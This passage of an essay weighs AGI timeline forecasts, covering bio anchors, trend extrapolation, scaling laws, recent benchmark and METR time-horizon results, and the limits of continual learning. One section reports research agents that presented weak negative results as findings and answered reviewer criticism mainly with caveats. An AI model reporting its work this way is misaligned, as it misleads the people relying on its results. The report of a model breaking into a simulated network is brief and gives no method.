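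This is a strong objection to treating a change of paradigm as a small gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is weaker against projections over a period in which one method keeps making use of more computing power, as happened after 2020.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, already agreed with much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI in the way the model assumes, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He valued the method for setting rough limits on what one can reasonably believe. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived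 by then. He would ordinarily translate that into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowered it to 50 percent because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky also responded to people who think that fundamental breakthroughs are still missing. He argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the need for breakthroughs makes the forecast too early only if AI researchers cannot achieve them in the coming decades. If money, talent and computing power are plentiful and one weakness holds the field back, a sustained effort may well fix it. This reply is much stronger against someone who doubts a 50 percent chance by 2060 than against someone who doubts a median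 of 2028, which leaves researchers almost no time to find and develop anything new.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most sharply over whether the calculation sets a latest plausible date at all. It does so only if the brute-force method would work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He expected a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a human brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT design to be enough either, but he considered something close to it a strong contender.

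Yudkowsky also held that Cotra's dates were too late. In the dialogue, his imagined opponents object that if her method might never work, her date is not an upper limit on when AGI will arrive, so the chance of a faster method does not show that the date is too late. He conceded that there was "some justice" in this. He thought the biological calculation gave very little information about AGI, and he favoured earlier dates for other reasons, based on his own view of the field. He was sure that methods more efficient than deep learning exist, but far less sure when anyone would find them.

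Later events have favoured Cotra and Yudkowsky on different points. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that, as of 2026, the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind had not occurred, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky expected earlier dates because he thought that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. According to the essay, deep learning did pay off quickly, so his conclusion stands even without a new paradigm.

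### Why forecasters extrapolate anyway

Defenders of extrapolation can accept that a new paradigm may be necessary and still start from current trends. Nobody can measure the growth rate of a method that does not exist yet, so a forecaster who abandons the trend has to guess. Sarma and colleagues think projections of computing power have predictive value because they are based on the economics of hardware and the decisions of investors who stand to lose money if they are wrong.

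Extrapolation has had at least one clear success in AI. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), who recount this in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suggest that most other AI forecasts did badly because their targets were much vaguer. Russell and Norvig knew exactly what rating a program had to reach because people and programs were rated on the same scale, but no such scale exists for AGI. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, also supports Dreyfus's warning, since its method succeeded at chess but did not lead to general intelligence.

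A long trend may already include changes of method. Astral Codex Ten identifies two bends in the recent record. The computation used in the largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, as deep learning took hold, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers introduced extensive reasoning at run time. Extending such a trend therefore does not assume that the method will stay the same. But a change of method can also alter the slope. Both of these changes sped up progress, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted too little.

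Yudkowsky replies that somebody in 2040 will look back and find a trend line on which everything happened on schedule, but nobody can say today which line that will be. This objection applies less to the chess forecast, because Russell and Norvig published it in advance. The same will be true of forecasts based on METR's time horizon or on revenue if the forecasters keep the measure and the threshold fixed. The AI Futures Project has added measures and changed thresholds as evidence came in, which is reasonable but makes its method harder to test.

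The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reached a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, based on five case studies, including the Dartmouth conference that launched the field in 1956 and Dreyfus's criticism of early AI. They found that models were superior to expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident. They recommended more uncertainty in predictions of every type, including those from models.

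These judgments rest on little evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* tried to score old long-range forecasts but found little to learn from them. Many were too vague to check, few stated how confident the forecaster was, and most had no simple baseline for comparison. AGI forecasts are harder still to assess because AGI does not yet exist and, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has no resolved forecasts on which to test its calibration.

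If the trend is the best guide available, that is a reason to centre a forecast near it, but it doesn't show how far reality may stray from the trend. Yudkowsky would dispute even the choice of centre. He argued that when a number has no real connection to the outcome, centring even a wide distribution on it is a mistake, and the honest answer is "I don't know". His objection is strongest against anchors drawn from biology and weaker against measurements of what AI systems do, which at least concern what the forecaster wants to predict.

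### The forecasts made before deep learning

As evidence for extrapolation, the AI Futures Project cites Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, who all forecast AGI from computing power years before deep learning dominated the field. The group thinks their dates have held up surprisingly well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. None of the three dates depended on knowing which method would succeed. If extrapolating computing power still gave roughly the right dates, a forecaster may not need to predict a change of paradigm to forecast timelines well.

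Moravec's forecast was the most explicit. He estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, according to Yudkowsky, but AGI did not arrive then. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubled every year, that difference alone would delay the projected date by 11 years.

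Moravec later changed his forecast from 2010 to 2040. If AGI were to arrive in 2030, his first forecast would have been 20 years too early and his second 10 years too late. The wait from 1988, when he made the first forecast, would have been 42 years rather than the 22 he expected. Anyone who credits him with foresight has to say which forecast counts and what rule they would have used to choose it at the time.

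The forecasts that people remember may also be unrepresentative. At nineteen, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He now treats that forecast as an example of the same error. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended. A fair test would score every forecast from the period that was based on computing power. Three favourable cases that people picked out decades later fall well short of that, particularly since all three relied on the same trend in computer chips.

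The standard of success is weak as well. AGI has not arrived, so "held up well" means that the old dates are close to current forecasts. Many of those forecasts are also based on computing power, so they may agree with the old ones because they share a method. Moravec's reasons for his date no longer look right either. He counted the computation needed to run a brain, but deep learning uses vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, which nobody in 1988 had much reason to expect.

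These forecasters may still have had a sound reason to rely on computing power. More of it lets researchers try methods that would have been hopeless before, so new paradigms may tend to appear once the hardware can support them. Computing power would then help predict when they appear to within a decade or two, which would explain why Moravec's hardware forecast could be right to within two years while his first date for AI was wrong by at least sixteen.

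### Ranges that are too narrow and medians that are off

Cotra's forecast covered a wide range, with 69 years between her 10 percent date and her roughly 80 percent date. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts place it. If those forecasts are right, her main fault was a median that was too late rather than a range that was too narrow.

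Most of the error came from underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a fixed result. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that this requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, but warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Including cheaper hardware and higher spending, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude, about the size suggested in Astral Codex Ten, would take 22 years to cross at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one.

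Before the outcome was clear, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it treated key inputs, including algorithmic efficiency, as fixed numbers instead of ranges that could change over time. Using a range for algorithmic efficiency alone would have given more probability to early dates, even without allowing for a new paradigm.

Kokotajlo's August forecast for the automated coder is open to the opposite criticism, that its range is too narrow. His 10 and 90 percent dates are little more than three years apart, and the speedup at Anthropic then surprised him because progress came faster than he expected. One surprise is weak evidence, since well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised too, but surprises would be more common if his ranges were too narrow.

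Lately, forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that most experts underestimated the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. Simon and Minsky overestimated AI progress, as did Moravec in 1988. Errors in both directions support widening forecast ranges at both ends. They don't justify moving every median later, and Astral Codex Ten criticises people who treat a forecast's uncertainty as permission to assume that nothing dramatic will happen soon.

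## What the record of progress shows about whether deep learning suffices

The error language models make when predicting text has fallen along a smooth curve as developers have made the models larger and trained them on more data. This curve is the longest record of how deep learning responds to scale. Both people who expect current methods to suffice and people who expect them to stall often cite it.

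### What scaling laws predict

Sarma and colleagues trace the curve to work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined in 2022. Hoffmann's group, at DeepMind, wrote it as:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, the average error per token in pretraining. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are power laws, so one shrinks by a fixed fraction whenever N doubles, and the other whenever D doubles.

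The group's fitted values were roughly E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, they give:

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the loss is 1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814. This step takes about 100 times as much computation, because training computation grows roughly with N × D. It halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.246 to 0.124. The model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 percent, and no amount of scaling would raise it past 18.5 percent.

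The equation predicts loss, but it can't be used to find the value of L at which a model could run a research programme. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is sound, and that a better model raises its probability for that token from 50 to 99 percent. Its average loss falls by only 0.0007. An important new ability can therefore barely lower the loss, while better guesses at names and punctuation can lower it noticeably. Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between such measures and general intelligence unclear. The equation also covers only pretraining, and much of the recent progress came from later stages of training.

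### Predictions of a wall

Some researchers expected deep learning to stall because of the same arithmetic. If halving the avoidable error takes 100 times as much computation, halving it twice takes 10,000 times as much, and the amount required soon becomes absurd. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) concluded from trends of this kind that limits on computing power would soon constrain a range of applications. It predicted that important benchmark milestones would become impossible to reach "if current trajectories hold", and that the field would have to move to methods that needed less computation.

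Developers kept paying for more computation and also made their methods more efficient. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The 2020 paper was right that a fixed method would become too expensive and that this would push researchers towards efficiency, but it would have been badly wrong to read it as a forecast that deep learning was nearly finished.

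In a March 2022 essay, Gary Marcus made the broader case that deep learning was hitting a wall. He argued that scaling laws were observed patterns that might not hold, that larger networks would still be unreliable where mistakes have serious consequences, and that progress required combining them with systems that manipulate symbols. But benchmark scores kept rising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and several models scored above 86 percent by 2024, close to the 90 percent that Sarma and colleagues give for human experts. These gains are evidence against a general wall, but much weaker evidence against Marcus's claim about reliability, since a model can do well on an exam and still fail unpredictably at work.

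Claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall" returned when reports spread that gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that later training and run-time reasoning were still producing gains, and both have continued to. Both times, the sceptics had a plausible case about one part of the method, and developers made progress by changing another part.

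### Tests designed to resist current methods

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, launched its competition in 2024 with the message that progress towards AGI had stalled and new ideas were needed. Its ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns unfamiliar skills rather than how much it has memorised. The first two versions use static puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, uses small games without instructions, so players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games.

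In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, scored 62.7 percent with the "Standard harness" and 99.9 percent with the "Provider Adapter". A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what carries over from one turn to the next. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long histories.

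The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The harness alone makes a large difference: Astra with no extra reasoning scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for Sol. Some of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore the result of a harness that did not retain what the model had worked out. Fixing that needed better engineering, a much smaller change than a new paradigm.

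ARC Prize had also expected that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

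Models improved as quickly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 98 percent, although Epoch had corrected the problem set between the two results.

The most recent surprise comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted route in, so the model had to find its own.

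| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | Over 86% (several models, 2024) | Same exam |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026; the later figure is OpenAI's own |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Standard harness both times |
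| Zero Energy | No successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Models without the public versions' safeguards |

OpenAI describes Astra as the result of long work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend), which are the current methods. Companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't rule out some unpublished technique. If the description is roughly complete, models passed these tests without a new paradigm, even at the lowest level.

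Marcus's supporters can point to how Astra played. It invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each game's objects and rules. In a separate trial where it could run code, it also wrote its own maze solvers and planners and checked their predictions against what happened. This resembles the combination of networks and symbols that Marcus recommended, but the network produced the symbols itself, without a programmer building in a second kind of system. The trial therefore supports his view that intelligence needs symbols more than his view that they have to be built in.

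These scores are also weaker evidence of the size of the advance than they seem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a benchmark can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent could be a small step in ability if many games share one difficulty. The ranking can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranks first on Epoch's combined index, with 166 points, and on its mathematics index, with 170, but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167.

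### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it is measured in human working time, which has a meaning outside the test. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and then gave models the same tasks.

On the METR chart that Naam reproduces, the horizon at an 80 percent success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about 4 hours in early 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 50 percent, the latest figure is about a working week, for GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both 50 percent figures from the news site The Information, which reported METR's update of 20 November 2026.

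The estimate of a week is less certain than the earlier figures. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, and by May METR regarded readings above 16 hours as unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, having two specialists each complete 50 new tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The human times for some tasks in the new suite are estimates, so part of the scale now depends on judgment.

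Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal advances either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth of a few years ago look less impressive and the growth since then look more impressive.

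Critics also object that a model that fails half the time isn't much use. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A simple curve through both points is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ 137)^0.81)

where t is the length of the task in minutes. Extended to 99 percent success, the curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. That is only an illustration, since Fithian's result shows that the true relation is not this smooth, but it shows how far a respectable 50 percent horizon can be from dependable work.

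If the curve keeps its shape as models improve, however, models will reach the same task lengths at higher reliability, only later. The 80 percent horizon is about 5.5 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. That is two and a half doublings, or a lag of about ten months if each doubling takes four months. The 99 percent horizon lags by nearly three years. The gap would be evidence that current methods will fail only if it were widening, and so far there is no clear sign of that. In the same thread, a commenter took GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against a forecast that it would reach 4 hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview reached 4 hours a few months after that date, though METR had revised its tasks by then.

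### Research without an answer key

A computer can check the answers to nearly all of these tests, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the check can supply the reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics and warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but cautioned that the index behind the finding covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

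Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to the web and specialised chips to produce a publishable answer to each. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

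The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with reviewers scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both projects, they abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went similarly.

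Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Both models are also older than Astra, a limitation that METR's November update partly addresses with tests of newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked these models to design evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

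Data from inside the AI companies tells a more mixed story. OpenAI's first figures on how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks covered January to July 2026, and Naam read them as flat. The update in November makes that reading hard to maintain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates these success rates for agents working alone:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
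|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. The comparison is imperfect because, according to OpenAI as cited in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

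Naam's newer argument concerns the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that agents complete with 80 percent success. He calculates that on real tasks this is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR's human times come from generally skilled people, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Accounting for a tenfold difference would still leave the METR-based estimate for OpenAI about three times longer than Naam's. Naam also finds that the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If that continues, agents will take longer to progress from occasional to dependable success, which would support the critics.

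Models' failures seem to depend on how easily the work can be checked, not only on how difficult it is. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet the same model could not produce an acceptable conference paper. A proof can be checked once it is written, but no program can decide whether a research direction is worth a month's work. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that current methods are more likely to suffice for an automated coder, whose work is mostly checkable, than for AGI.

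How far all this should move a probability depends mainly on how good a method that will eventually fail could be expected to look by now. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 percent chance that LLMs will reach AGI. She thinks the run of broken benchmarks was 90 percent likely if they will, and 60 percent likely if they will stall at some later point. Her new probability is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

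She then considers LLMs' failures at open-ended research, which she thinks were 50 percent likely if LLMs will reach transformative AI and 80 percent likely if they won't. That brings her back down to 48 percent. A critic who was confident that LLMs could never do research-level mathematics should update more. If the benchmark results had only a 10 percent chance under his theory, they alone should move him from 50 to 90 percent. The record therefore counts heavily against the critics who predicted that progress would stall early, and only modestly against those who always expected LLMs to excel at checkable tasks and fail at the rest.

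### The argument from the brain

Astral Codex Ten points to the brain as proof that a neural network can produce general intelligence, and therefore thinks developers will very probably build AGI from neural networks too. It adds that AGI will probably use deep learning, which it considers a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer, although the two are not exactly alike.

The argument is strong against the claim that networks of simple units cannot think in principle. Biological neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, but if only the computation they perform matters, a large enough artificial network could imitate them. However, the argument shows only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them.

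A tiny network shows the difference between what a network can compute and what a known method can train it to compute. The network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can do this, but three such units can. One switches on when at least one input is 1, another when both are, and the output unit when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers in the 1960s knew that such networks existed, but the standard training rule of the time worked only for a single layer and gave no way to adjust the units in between. The method that modern deep learning uses to adjust them became widely known only in 1986.

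The brain may owe its abilities to things that present training lacks. Neuroscientists don't agree on how it adjusts its connections as it learns. Its initial wiring also comes from evolution, which Cotra estimates took vastly more computation than a single human upbringing. Developers start instead with random weights and a design of their own, which may or may not be an adequate substitute. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so differences from the brain don't in themselves show that the substitute is inadequate.

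A forecaster can therefore accept the argument completely and still doubt that LLMs will reach AGI.

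## Abilities that current methods may lack

Critics who doubt that LLMs will reach AGI usually name an ability that people have and the models seem to lack, such as learning on the job or learning from a few examples. Even if the models do lack it, developers may be able to add it without changing the basic method. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) see "relatively broad consensus" that current methods will not reach human-level AGI as they stand. But they describe most of the missing pieces as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because large teams are already working on them with leading models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a new architecture or a new way of optimising it. The distinction is blurred, and models of how the world works appear in both categories.

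### Learning after training

An LLM's weights are frozen after training, so whatever it learns during a conversation exists only in its context (the text it is working from) and is lost afterwards unless other software saves it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

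In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a biologist who said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when a new employee could learn both tasks from a few comments.

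Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because new learning damages old learning, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that answer, so training raises that weight to 3, and the network then wrongly answers 4 to the original input. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both right answers, but training on the new example alone never changes the second weight.

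IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Developers can mix old examples with the new ones, limit how much training changes the weights that matter for earlier tasks, or add new capacity for each new skill. In the two-weight network, mixing in the old example would lead training to the right answer.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting by teaching small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. When the researchers taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. A further experiment showed that retention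 of a fact depended on how they taught the later facts and hardly at all on how they had taught that fact. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it kept a median of 69 percent of the increase in the probability it gave to the original statement.

Forgetting therefore depends heavily on the choice of training data, which suggests that better training could reduce it further. But a model that loses more than half of twenty facts is far from being able to remember a year's work. By comparison, the original model answered 91 percent of questions correctly when the researchers put the relevant fact in its prompt, although they marked those answers more leniently.

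That result favours giving a frozen model notes, the main substitute for changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on the model Mistral Large succeeded on its first try at 6.4 percent of tasks without a memory, 10.3 percent with notes from its own experience and 17.0 percent with instruction. With notes compiled by a Claude Sonnet model, it succeeded at 28.9 percent. Much of the agent's limitation therefore came from its notes rather than its frozen weights.

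*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests frozen models on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed 23.3 percent of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. Assignments the agent never reached count as failures, so these scores don't by themselves show a failure to learn. An agent with a 75 percent chance of passing each assignment would complete 0.75^5, or 24 percent, of the tasks and pass 46 percent of the assignments. The results therefore fit both an agent that learns nothing and one whose learning keeps up with harder assignments. To tell these apart, researchers would need to repeat the test while wiping the agent's memory before each task.

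Optimists think that long contexts could make weight updates unnecessary. Patel sets out their case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. If an employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold the text from those six months in its context. At 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, 125 working days would come to 3.75 million tokens. Developers could also retrain the model regularly on records of its work.

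Patel replies that a context can't grow indefinitely. In a standard transformer, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the context doubles this work for each new token. He also thinks that people generalise partly because they compress what they learn instead of storing it word for word. He says that AI companies use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to serve users, and that the models learn nothing lasting from it.

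The best way for a model to keep learning may depend on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that change prompts, compress contexts or update weights. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The paper concludes that some changes in a model's surroundings require updating its weights, while outside software can handle others.

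Researchers at Anthropic have been more optimistic than Patel. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, argues that methods for updating weights may be closer than people assume. But on 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed LLMs as "largely static" and proposed a separate "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new knowledge. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep weights frozen. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that customers trust a model because it works the same way today as it did yesterday, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for each user.

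### Learning from little data

By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 280,000 times as many. The gap in driving is similar. A writer who covered alternatives to LLMs for Transformer passed her driving test after about 50 hours of practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, and still make odd mistakes.

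These comparisons leave out what the person brings to the task, including years of seeing and moving and a brain shaped by evolution. LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs of the time. He argues that text is too poor a source to learn from. But people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't explain much of the difference.

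Data efficiency matters more as text becomes scarce. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens, they would reach that size in a little over two years. Running out may matter less than it seems. In the equation that Hoffmann's group fitted, an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.726, barely above the floor of 1.690, though an important ability can depend on a difference that small.

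Developers can also generate training data. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem 10 percent of the time. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. An automatic check picks out the correct answer, and the next model trains on it. Without a check, developers don't know which attempts to keep, and repeated training on unfiltered output can make models worse. Genewein and colleagues think data from simulations and real-world interaction may overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly.

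Patel doubts that this will work for everything people do, because a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of an agent can each try to fix their own copy of the same program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. He expects developers to get around this problem by having AI build copies of websites, but nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times.

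The optimists' answer, which Patel also presents, is that training is a one-time cost shared among billions of sessions. They think the speed at which a model learns within a session matters more, and this has been improving. Kokotajlo adds that a company could learn from its whole fleet of deployed agents. If a million agents each meet one unusual case, the next model can train on a million cases. This would help most with problems that many customers share and least with specifics such as one laboratory's habits. When Kokotajlo made this argument at the end of 2025, he was unsure how far models had progressed toward human data efficiency and said he wouldn't be surprised if they had covered only a small fraction of the distance.

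### World models and planning

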